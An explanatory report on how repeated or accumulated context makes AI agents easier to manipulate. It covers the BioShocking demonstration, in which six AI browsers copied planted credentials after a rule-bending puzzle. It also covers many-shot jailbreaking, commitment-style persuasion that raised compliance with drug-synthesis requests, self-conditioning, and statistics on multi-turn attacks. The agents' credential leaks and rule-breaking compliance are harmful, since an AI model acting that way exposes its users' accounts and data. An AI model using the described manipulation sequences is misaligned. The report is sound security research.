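# Suggestibility of AI agents after repeated prompts, and what it means for security

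## What an agent carries from one prompt to the next

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file store or an email account, in a loop to carry out a task. Like every language model, it produces each output from the text it is given, which researchers call the context. An agent's context keeps growing as it accumulates the user's instructions, web pages, tool results, the model's own earlier replies and notes from past sessions. Suggestibility is the degree to which text in the context changes an agent's answers or actions without giving it good reason to change them. The open security question is whether a series of inputs makes an agent easier to manipulate than a single input does. Anyone who controls a web page that an agent visits controls part of its context, and can spread that part over as many steps as they like.

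### The BioShocking demonstration

A demonstration from June 2026 seems to show this kind of build-up. LayerX, a browser-security company, built a web page with a puzzle and asked six products to solve it and win. Five were AI browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser) and one was Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Such products can click, type and access sites where the user is already signed in (The Hacker News, 2026). LayerX named its technique BioShocking, after a video game whose main character obeys a trigger phrase against his will.

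The puzzle rewarded wrong answers. Punto Informatico's *BioShocking* reports that the agents first entered the correct result of a simple sum, but after the page marked it wrong, they picked up the allusion to George Orwell's *1984* and entered the wrong number instead. The last step presented copying login credentials from a code repository belonging to the user's employer as another move in the game. All six products complied without flagging the step as a breach of their rules, and the output afterwards included a message that the game was won. The "credentials" were a harmless text file that the researchers had planted for the test.

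LayerX had reported the problem to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, so the results describe the products as they stood then. According to LayerX, Atlas was fixed, the Comet report was closed or ignored, the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply, and a patch for the Claude extension failed. This is only LayerX's account. Infosecurity Magazine said in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that it had contacted the vendors, but the article included no reply from them. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, the only product on the list with a working fix, and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026.

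LayerX also sells protection for AI browsers, and Akamai (2026) completed its purchase of the company on 2 July, days after the report, under a deal from May worth about $205 million. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though it gives no reason to think that the agents refused and LayerX hid it.

The larger problem is the experiment's design. The argument is that agents refuse to leak credentials, but these agents leaked them after playing the game, so the game removed the refusal. To support the first step, the researchers would have to give the same agents the same final request without the puzzle. LayerX states that an agent should refuse such a request, but it reports no such test and doesn't say how many attempts it made per product. In Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*, LayerX's head of product marketing, Eyal Arazi, said that the agent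 would have refused under normal circumstances, but he gave no figures. He also said that what works for one user may not work for another, which makes the missing counts matter more.

He may be right about the refusal, but it isn't safe to assume so. The Hacker News describes an earlier LayerX demonstration in which a single click was enough to hijack Comet and steal data, with no game involved. Without the control, BioShocking shows that six products would hand over credentials at the end of a particular sequence, but not that the earlier steps had any effect.

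Even a control would leave several possible causes. One is the rewarded wrong answers, and only this one involves any build-up. Malwarebytes' *BioShocking* (2026) reports that the page also explicitly stated that the usual rules did not apply, and a statement like that might work on its own in one message. The user had asked the agent to win, so each step of the game carried some of the user's authority. The final step also described its target in the game's terms, so an agent could have copied the text without recognizing it as a credential.

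### How earlier text reaches the next output

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's invoices in their email and put the totals in a spreadsheet.

The context opens with the system prompt, a standing text in which the developer states the assistant's purpose, tools and rules. The user's message comes next. To search a mailbox, the model outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a mail search for "invoice". The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so an ordinary program wrapped around it recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then processes the whole context again from the start, including its tool call and the result, and produces the next output. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final reply instead of a tool call.

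Strangers' text reaches an agent through tool results. The emails in the example come from whoever wrote to the user, and a browsing agent reads whatever a site's owner put on the page. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page, but the labels are themselves text, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail. According to The Hacker News, agents in AI browsers receive the web page and the user's instructions as a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

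On long jobs, the context can approach the limit of how much text the model can take in at once. Many systems then have the model summarize the older part and replace that part with the summary, so the agent no longer works from the original text. Some agents also save notes for later sessions. Olejnik, a security researcher, points out that ChatGPT loads the notes in its account-level memory into every later chat, on any device, so a planted note can outlast the conversation that produced it.

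This cycle does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. On the fortieth call the model is the same function as on the first, with a longer input. Many systems store intermediate results between calls to save time, but they compute those results from the same text, so storing them adds no information. A developer may later train a new model on old transcripts, but that happens outside the cycle.

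An earlier prompt can affect an agent's later behaviour only through text that the model reads again. The text may be the prompt itself, the model's reply to it, a summary, a saved note, or a file that the agent altered and reopened. Researchers can therefore delete one turn from a transcript, or replace the model's reply with a different one, and run the rest again to see what changes, which they can't do with a human witness.

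In BioShocking, the context at the final request would have included the user's instruction to win, the page's feedback on the sums, and the agent's earlier answer that followed the odd rule. Any of these might have caused the effect, and testing transcripts with one of them removed would have shown which did.

### What the word "suggestibility" covers

The term "suggestibility" comes from the psychology of memory. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) takes it from Daniel Schacter's "seven sins of memory", where it means working false information into what one recalls because someone else suggested it. For language models, the paper defines it as "incorporating false or misleading information into responses due to inaccuracies in user-provided prompts". In the paper's example, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, correctly calculated that twice the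 derivative of 3x² is 12x. The researchers then asked whether the answer was wrong and gave a spurious reason for doubting it. Bard replaced the correct answer with an incorrect one, supported by incorrect working.

That definition is too narrow for agents. It covers only falsehoods written by the user, but much of an agent's context comes from pages, tools and other agents, and much manipulation consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false. This report therefore uses a wider definition, which covers any text that changes an agent's answers or actions without good reason.

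The analogy with memory also fails because a model that accepts a suggestion usually still has the original text, unaltered, in its context, whereas a witness's original memory may be beyond recovery. The closest thing to a distorted memory in an agent is a bad summary, because the original text is gone. Berberette and colleagues describe a related failure, source amnesia, in which a person remembers a piece of information but not where it came from. This may be the better analogy for an agent that treats a sentence from a web page as if its user had written it.

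Sycophancy overlaps with suggestibility, but it always leans towards what the user appears to think. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, treat it as a form of suggestibility that models pick up from training on human feedback. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Mistral models, all of them now old. On politics and philosophy, the models tended to agree with the user's stated view, even when the researchers presented opposite views on the same topic. When asked to describe ten well-known poems attributed to 60 wrong authors, the models mostly went along with the mistake. Wrong hints had much less effect on questions with a definite answer, such as arithmetic problems, though the smallest models followed them more often. An agent that isn't sycophantic towards its user could still be suggestible if the content of a web page swayed it.

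Suggestibility is a property of an agent that attacks such as prompt injection may exploit. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. One message can be enough, so a successful injection is not evidence that the effects of earlier prompts built up. Malwarebytes distinguishes prompt injection from goal manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, such as from helping the user to winning a game. It says BioShocking involves both.

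The hardest distinction to draw is between suggestibility and legitimate updating. A useful agent often changes course because of what it reads. If a tool result shows that a file has moved, for example, the agent should look in the new place. A change is legitimate when the new text, given its source, is a good reason for that particular change. A shop's web page can be decent evidence of the shop's opening hours, but it has no authority over whether an agent may copy its user's passwords. Distinguishing the two therefore requires a judgement about evidence and authority, which cannot be replaced by measuring how much the agent's behaviour changed.

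### Two senses of "conditioning"

Descriptions of attacks like BioShocking often borrow terms from research on animal learning. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes the puzzle as "conditioning the AI agent to believe that normal rules do not apply". In psychology, conditioning means that repeated pairing of stimuli or repeated reward changes an animal, so that it later responds differently even when the stimuli and rewards used in training are absent.

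In statistics the word means much less. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. A language model computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

In this sense, every model output is "conditioned" on its context, even the output of an agent that resists manipulation perfectly. We can't tell from the formula alone how much earlier text affects the output, or in which direction.

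The puzzle's rewards added a record to the model's context in which wrong answers led to success, but they gave the model no training signal. Such a record might still produce behaviour that looks like a trained habit. Some researchers explain this in Bayesian terms, as inference from accumulating evidence about what kind of situation the text describes. Cumulative conditioning is the narrower, testable claim that a series of inputs makes an agent more likely to comply with a later one while its weights stay the same.

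### Measuring the shift

Testing that claim takes a comparison. Let x be a question and y a possible answer. Put the question to the model alone and record p(y | x), the probability that it gives y. Then add some context c, put the same question again, and record p(y | x, c). The belief shift is the difference:

belief shift = p(y | x, c) − p(y | x)

If a model picks an answer 10% of the time without a recommendation and 60% of the time after reading one from a stranger, the shift is 50 percentage points. "Shift" here means a change in output and doesn't imply that models hold beliefs.

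Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, applied the measure to three open models, Llama 2, Mixtral and Falcon. A "judge" model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, first alone and then after reading advice from an "advocate" model instructed to argue for a particular option, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the judge instead of sampling answers. They found that the advice strongly influenced the judges, and that presenting the advocate as more expert or more confident added only a small effect.

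Their main measure, which they call influence, is how often the judge picks the option the advocate recommends, regardless of what it would have picked alone. This needs careful interpretation because, if the advocate argues for each of four options in turn, a judge that ignores it completely will still agree with it one time in four. The change in probability, which they also report, avoids this problem because it is measured against the judge's unaided answer.

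Their results also show why a shift alone does not establish suggestibility. Advice with reasons moved the judges less than a bare recommendation did. That would be odd for a reader who weighs evidence, unless the reasons were poor and the judge could detect this, as Anagnostidis and Bulian suggest. Mixtral, the most capable of the three, was less likely to follow wrong advice on datasets where its unaided accuracy was high. Some of the movement was therefore sensible, but when the judges read arguments for several options at once, they were less accurate than with no advice.

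For agents, an action a, such as sending a particular file, replaces the answer y, and the question x becomes a task with its tools and starting conditions. Researchers still compare p(a | x, c) with p(a | x), but they can rarely get these probabilities directly from the model, because an agent can reach the same harmful result by many routes and each step changes what it reads next. Instead, they run the whole task many times from the same starting point and measure the share of runs in which the action occurs. Attack researchers call this share the attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is counted per attempt or per whole conversation.

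Comparing two conditions by counting outcomes takes many runs, because small counts are noisy. With 20 runs in each condition and true rates near one half, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so even a gap of 30 points could be due to chance.

For a series of inputs c₁, …, cₙ there is one more comparison to make, and it is the one that most demonstrations leave out. Comparing the full series with no added context gives the effect of everything together, the final request included. To isolate the contribution of the earlier inputs, one has to hold the final input fixed:

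contribution of earlier inputs = p(a | x, c₁, …, cₙ) − p(a | x, cₙ)

BioShocking reports a high estimate of the first term, how often agents copied the credentials after the puzzle, but doesn't state the number of attempts. It gives no estimate of the second term, how often they would have copied them without the puzzle. If that rate was near zero, the puzzle caused nearly all of the copying. If it was just as high, the puzzle had no effect and the finding is an ordinary prompt injection. A careful version of the test would also try harmless pages of the same length in place of the puzzle, since any long preamble might make an agent follow its original instructions less reliably.

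### When the output is an action

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone relies on it, and the reader can discard it. An agent's output may take effect before anyone reads it. The user can then change a setting back or revoke stolen credentials, though perhaps only after a thief has used them. They cannot retrieve a file that has gone to an outsider, and they can restore a deleted record only if somebody kept a copy.

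An agent's access makes this worse in browsers. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, so a page of puzzles cannot read a bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can read both tabs may carry information from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven agentic browsers. According to the University of Washington, where both work, four of the seven created ways around the policy, and the team carried out a successful proof-of-concept attack on one. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that built its own exploits,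 recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents. LayerX proposes that the browser ask the user before it reads from a signed-in account.

Smaller shifts also matter when an agent's actions are irreversible. Suppose some added context raises the chance of a bad output from 1% to 3%. Hardly anyone would notice this in a quiz. But an agent that meets a thousand such contexts would take about thirty harmful actions instead of about ten, and the user may be unable to undo any of them.

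## The view that accumulated context changes the model

One explanation is that added text could make an agent more likely to take a harmful action because of how language models are trained. During training, the model predicts the next words of an enormous number of documents by very different writers. To do this well, it has to use the earlier text in a document to predict what follows. If a shop assistant in a transcript has insulted four customers in a row, a well-trained model gives a fifth insult a higher probability. Further training makes the model respond by default as one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. The model can still produce other characters, and on this view the right context can bring one of them out.

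"Changes the model" is shorthand, since the weights stay fixed during a session and the context changes which of many possible behaviours the model produces next. Each input counts as evidence about the kind of conversation and the sort of character answering. One strange message is weak evidence against a strong default, but a long series of them could outweigh that default. If so, the model could refuse a request at the start of a session and comply with the same request an hour later.

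Researchers call the underlying ability in-context learning. A model shown ten English words with their French translations will usually translate an eleventh without instructions or retraining. Researchers agree that models can do this, but disagree about whether the same process can wear down a refusal.

### From evidence to a formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula precise enough to fail. They take one concept, c, such as a character with psychopathic traits, and its complement, c′, which covers every other way of answering, including the usual assistant's. If x is the context, Bayes' rule gives the odds of c against c′:

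o(c | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first ratio is the prior odds, or how strongly the model leans towards c before it reads any examples. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better c predicts the text in the context than c′ does. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that evidence simply adds up:

log o(c | x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

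In these experiments, each example is a question with an answer that fits concept c. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses log-likelihood in proportion to the number of answers that don't fit it. All N answers fit c and none fit c′, so c loses nothing and c′ loses an amount proportional to N. The evidence for c would then grow linearly with N, with the hundredth example counting as much as the first.

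Actual models gain less from each further example. Earlier measurements suggest that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error on the nth example shrinks as a power law, roughly A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Summing this over N examples gives the total evidence, about γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues take this diminishing gain from observed behaviour, not from Bayes' rule, so their Bayesian formula is partly empirical.

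They also include activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its outputs towards a concept. The full formula is:

log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering and a is how strongly the log odds respond to it. The constant b is the log prior odds, which is negative for a character that the model rarely adopts. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they carry, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. In ordinary use nobody steers the model, so m is zero and the formula reduces to:

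log o(c | x) = b + γN^(1−α)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log odds into a probability: p(c | x) = σ(log o(c | x)). At log odds of zero the two concepts are equally likely, and each one-unit increase multiplies the odds by about 2.7. (Equation 5 in the paper has minus signs in front of both terms, which gives the same result only with the mirrored sigmoid that the appendix uses.) If we assume that each concept determines the answer, p(c | x) is also the probability that the model answers in character.

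Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which c overtakes c′:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

### A worked example

These illustrative numbers do not come from any real model. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −6 + √N. The last column shows the same calculation with a lower starting point, b = −8.

| Examples (N) | Probability with b = −6 | Probability with b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
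| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 2% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |

The first four examples add two units of log odds, and so do the twenty examples between N = 16 and N = 36. But the first four raise the probability by less than two percentage points, while the twenty raise it by 38, because the sigmoid is S-shaped. Behaviour hardly moves at first, then changes quickly around the threshold, and finally levels off. Someone who tested this model with four examples would see it resist about 98 times in 100 and might reasonably call it safe, although the evidence had been building up from the start.

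Each example also adds less than the one before. The first adds one unit of log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05. The rapid change in the middle of the curve therefore comes from the sigmoid, not from suddenly stronger evidence.

Training that makes a model less inclined towards a character corresponds to a lower b. Moving b from −6 to −8 cuts the starting odds to about a seventh and raises the threshold from 36 examples to 64. No finite value of b removes the threshold, but a low enough b could put it beyond the amount of text a model can read at once. The discount, α, matters even more. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75, with b at −6, would move the threshold from 36 examples to 6⁴, or 1,296. Whether an attacker could reach the threshold thus depends on constants that researchers have to measure separately for each model and behaviour.

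### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of personality questions, each based on a different character. Three of the characters had psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic traits, one believed in moral nihilism, and one believed that life has no meaning. Each set contained 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether it would say something like each one. The character's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model could not score well by always agreeing. The researchers placed up to 128 answered questions in the context and read the probability of each answer to a new question directly from the model.

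They fitted the four constants separately for each model and set of questions, using averages over 100 random sequences of examples at each length. On data left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five characters, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. All three models are small, with about 7 to 9 billion weights.

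These correlations are impressive, but they mainly support the claim that the starting odds and the evidence add together. They do not show that anyone could predict a model's response to a hundred examples from its response to ten, because Bigelow and colleagues left out steering strengths rather than context lengths, so the fitting had already used data from every length. Positive steering moved the whole S-curve to the left, so that the model needed fewer examples, and negative steering moved it to the right, as the formula requires. Very strong steering broke the pattern and drove the answers towards chance. Long stretches of data near 100% probably also make a high correlation easier to achieve.

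Being larger does not seem to protect a model. Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times as large as the smallest Llama tested, followed the same formula with a correlation of 0.98, and it began to match the characters after only a few examples. A larger model may be quicker to recognise the pattern. The formula also held fairly well outside the original questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on a three-label task. The examples in that task swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

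The results are averages over many conversations, so they give developers limited information about any single one. If each conversation switched abruptly from one character to the other, but at a different point, the average would still be a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual outputs.

The experiments also used only contexts in which every example pointed the same way, which hardly ever happens in real use. Before it is simplified for perfect agreement, the formula for the evidence is γN^(−α) multiplied by the number of matching answers minus the number of non-matching ones. With the constants of the worked example, 36 matching answers give a probability of 50%, and adding 12 answers in the usual assistant's character lowers it to about 7%. The experiments did not test such mixtures, but the calculation suggests that a long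 record of normal work could protect an agent. However, the formula can't be used to determine how many "examples" a system prompt or an ordinary tool result is worth.

### The many-shot findings of 2024

The experiments with personality questions grew out of an attack that Anil, Durmus and colleagues had described two years earlier in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attack put hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour into a single long prompt. Its effectiveness followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, up to hundreds, and it worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time. Such attacks had only just become feasible because developers had extended the amount of text their models could take in.

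Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, reports that models also improved on harmless tasks as they were given more examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack. This comparison matters more for the evidence view than the attack itself does. The attack seems to draw on the ability that lets a user teach a model a new format by showing it a few cases, and removing that ability would make the model less useful.

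The researchers also tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning. According to co-author Rylan Schaeffer, this raised the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law the same. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, lowering b while keeping γ and α fixed would have the same effect. Schaeffer reports more success with modifying the prompt before it reaches the model. In one case, this cut the attack's effectiveness from 61% to 2%. All of these results come from models that are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

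Many-shot attacks take only a single turn, but they are also an extreme case of accumulation because that one message contains all of the demonstrations. On the evidence view, the number of turns matters only if the turns contain something relevant. A forty-turn conversation about the weather might contain no evidence for a harmful character. One blunt statement that the usual rules are suspended, like the one Malwarebytes found on the BioShocking page, could in principle outweigh dozens of mild examples.

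### A small request before a larger one

In a many-shot attack, the attacker invents the model's earlier replies. The model can also supply real ones by agreeing to a minor request. Similarly, people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger, similar one, which psychologists who study persuasion call commitment.

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and other institutions tested seven such principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used two requests that the model was supposed to refuse, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each request and principle, they compared a prompt that used the principle with a control prompt. They ran 1,000 conversations in each of the 28 conditions, or 28,000 in total. Another language model judged whether each reply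 complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Commitment had the largest effect. The user first asked for a milder insult, or how to synthesize a harmless compound, and made the objectionable request after the model had complied. Compliance rose from 18.8% to 100% for the insult request and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug request. Across all seven principles, average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

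The comparison does not isolate the effect of commitment, because the control was the final request on its own, with no earlier exchange. The difference therefore combines the effects of having any previous turn, of the related request, and of the model's agreement to it.

In the same study, the control for the scarcity principle also began with an earlier exchange, in which the user asked for help with an unnamed task and the model said yes. After that exchange, the model complied with the drug request in 47.9% of conversations, compared with 0.7% when the request stood alone. A friendly but unspecific opening may therefore explain a good part of the drug result. The refusal was fragile even without an earlier exchange. When a control prompt praised human beings and then asked the same question in a single message, the model answered 99.9% of the time.

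The insult result holds up better. The two controls with a neutral earlier exchange produced insults in 12.2% and 13.2% of conversations, less than the 18.8% for the request alone. An extra turn did not raise the rate by itself, so something in the mild-insult exchange must have caused the jump to 100%. It could have been the user's request, the model's reply or both. To find out, the researchers would have had to keep the mild request and replace the model's reply with a refusal. It's also debatable whether this counts as suggestibility. Someone who has just asked for one silly insult and now wants another is obviously joking, which is a fairly good reason to play along.

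A pilot with the larger GPT-4o gave weaker results. Roughly half of the conversations came from conditions in which the model nearly always refused or nearly always complied, which left little room for persuasion to show an effect. In the remaining conversations, the seven principles together raised compliance by about 10 percentage points.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the same team (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three newer, smaller models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked about six regulated substances and ran 126,000 conversations. The seven principles together raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a much smaller gain than in the earlier experiment. Each principle raised compliance in all three models, and commitment raised it from 47%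 to 83%.

The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes discussed, because a persuasion effect cannot show up if the answer never varies, so these percentages do not measure how often the models help with drug synthesis in general. In the researchers' example, the control for commitment was again the request without an earlier turn. The replication therefore supports the claim that a related earlier exchange makes compliance more likely, and extends it to models from three companies, but it does not show how much of the effect depends on the model having agreed.

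Meincke and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They suggest that models learn the pattern from human writing, which contains many cases of people staying consistent with what they have already agreed to. They also point to training on human feedback, in which people reward cooperative replies. Both ideas fit the evidence view quite well. A character that has answered one question about synthesis is more likely than average to answer others, so a model predicting the character's next line will assign a higher probability to another answer.

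### The model's own replies as evidence

The commitment experiments can't isolate the effect of the model's own reply, but other researchers have edited such replies directly. They used simple calculations instead of objectionable requests.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all of the models could do a single turn perfectly, but their accuracy fell over many turns. This may have been because long contexts are hard to handle whatever they contain, or because the models were influenced by the mistakes in their own earlier replies.

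To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. Even with an entirely correct history, a model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, because of the length alone. At the same length, the model became less accurate as the researchers added more errors to the history. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning.

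Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were largely immune to it. This seriously limits the evidence view, at least for arithmetic, because many current agents run on thinking models.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested how a single false value affects a long task. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote the number of records so far in every reply. In normal runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own replies, somewhere after the hundredth step, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. When Serval added an outside reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the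 correct number within one or two steps, again in all 20 runs.

This is a small study of one model by one author. Continuing from the last written number is a sensible way to count, and nothing in particular indicated that the model's record was wrong. But an agent on a long job is often in the same position, because it uses its earlier replies as a record of what has happened, and false entries look the same as true ones.

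In Serval's study, blocks of irrelevant text before each step made the count go wrong in every run, although nothing in them pointed to a wrong number. Added context can therefore disrupt an agent without persuading it of anything, so a test of accumulating evidence needs a control with harmless text of the same length.

Neither study involves a safety decision, so applying their results to harmful concessions is an inference. The results on reasoning suggest that wrong sums and harmful concessions may differ. Reasoning largely removed the influence of earlier mistakes in the running total, but commitment still had a large effect on three models with reasoning switched on. One possible explanation is that a model can redo a sum from the original numbers and ignore its previous answer, while granting a request is a matter of judgement, where an earlier decision in a similar case looks like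 a relevant precedent. A model that thinks longer might even give the precedent more weight. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

If concessions do work this way, they create a feedback loop. Once an agent has granted a minor request, the transcript includes that agreement, which makes the model somewhat more likely to grant a similar request. Each new agreement is then added to the transcript as well. Refusals would also accumulate, so an early refusal could make later ones more likely.

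An agent feeds more text into this loop than a chatbot does, because it writes so much of its own context. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how flawed intermediate results return as input to later decisions, and warns that repeated self-review can entrench an early bias instead of correcting it. For BioShocking, the evidence view predicts that the agents would have been less likely to copy the credentials if they had seen the same puzzle on the same page but had given only correct answers beforehand.

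## The view that repeated attempts and divided tasks explain the results

A long attack can succeed more often than a short one even if nothing in the conversation makes the model easier to persuade. An attacker with ten messages has up to ten chances to succeed, and can use each refusal to word the next message better. They can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless and ask for them one at a time.

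Most of the evidence on long attacks comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually compare one prompt with a whole conversation. That comparison helps judge how dangerous long attacks are, but it can't show whether they succeed because the model changes during the conversation or because the attacker gets more prompts.

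### What luck alone would produce

Suppose that each try has the same probability p of success and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 5% chance of success, ten tries all fail about 60% of the time, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 40% of the time. Someone who compared 5% with 40% might conclude that the conversation had made the model eight times as compliant, even though its chance of complying with each try stayed at 5%.

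Repeated attempts multiply an attack's success rate most for the most robust models. Five tries raise a 2% success rate to almost 10%, nearly a fivefold increase, while a 50% rate cannot quite double. Large ratios between the success rates of long and short attacks therefore partly reflect low starting rates.

An attack that rarely works will probably succeed if it is tried often enough. Dziemian (2026), writing for the security company Gray Swan, describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once. That is an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. If one attempt in 10,000 worked, a model facing that many would have had only about a 12% chance of withstanding them all.

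Retrying can't help, though, if an attempt has no chance of success. VentureBeat reports that one kind of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The formula would put that last figure at almost 100%. It overestimates because some attacks are much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten has an even chance of working on each try and the other nine never work. The average is again 5% per try, but ten tries raise the success rate only to about 10%, because only one request in ten can ever succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each harmful request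 its own probability of success. If the tries are independent, averaging the success rates of such requests can never give a higher result than putting their average probability into the simple formula.

Published tests also found fewer successful attacks than the formula for equal, independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections broke through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. The formula predicts 38% in ten and 99% in a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% in one attempt to 20.0% within fifteen, where the formula predicts 38%. The rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after fifteen.

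So the formula overestimates what blind repetition achieves. If a multi-turn attack does as well as the formula predicts, the attacker has probably done something more effective than repeating themselves.

### Cisco's comparison of fifteen models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single prompts with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt to the model's replies. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 2,006 single prompts each, and analysed 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Cisco concludes in its own summary that protection has to move outside the model, and mentions its product AI Defense there.

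To compare these rates with the retry baseline, we need n, the number of tries in an attack. Because the published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, n is the number of turns in each attack, not the number of attacks in each conversation (about 4.8, from 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations). Conley and Chang don't give the number of turns per attack. Conversations in an earlier Cisco study averaged five to ten turns, so five and ten are reasonable guesses for n.

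The two baseline columns and the last column below were calculated from Cisco's published rates and are not Cisco's own results. The last column gives the number of independent tries, each equally likely to succeed, that would produce the observed multi-turn rate.

| Model | One prompt | Baseline, 5 tries | Baseline, 10 tries | One multi-turn attack | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10% | 20% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
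| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13% | 24% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 22% | 38% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63% | 86% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88% | 98% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 75% | 94% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 88% | 98% | 7.9% | 0.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 99% | over 99.9% | 28.9% | 0.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 30.9% | 0.4 |

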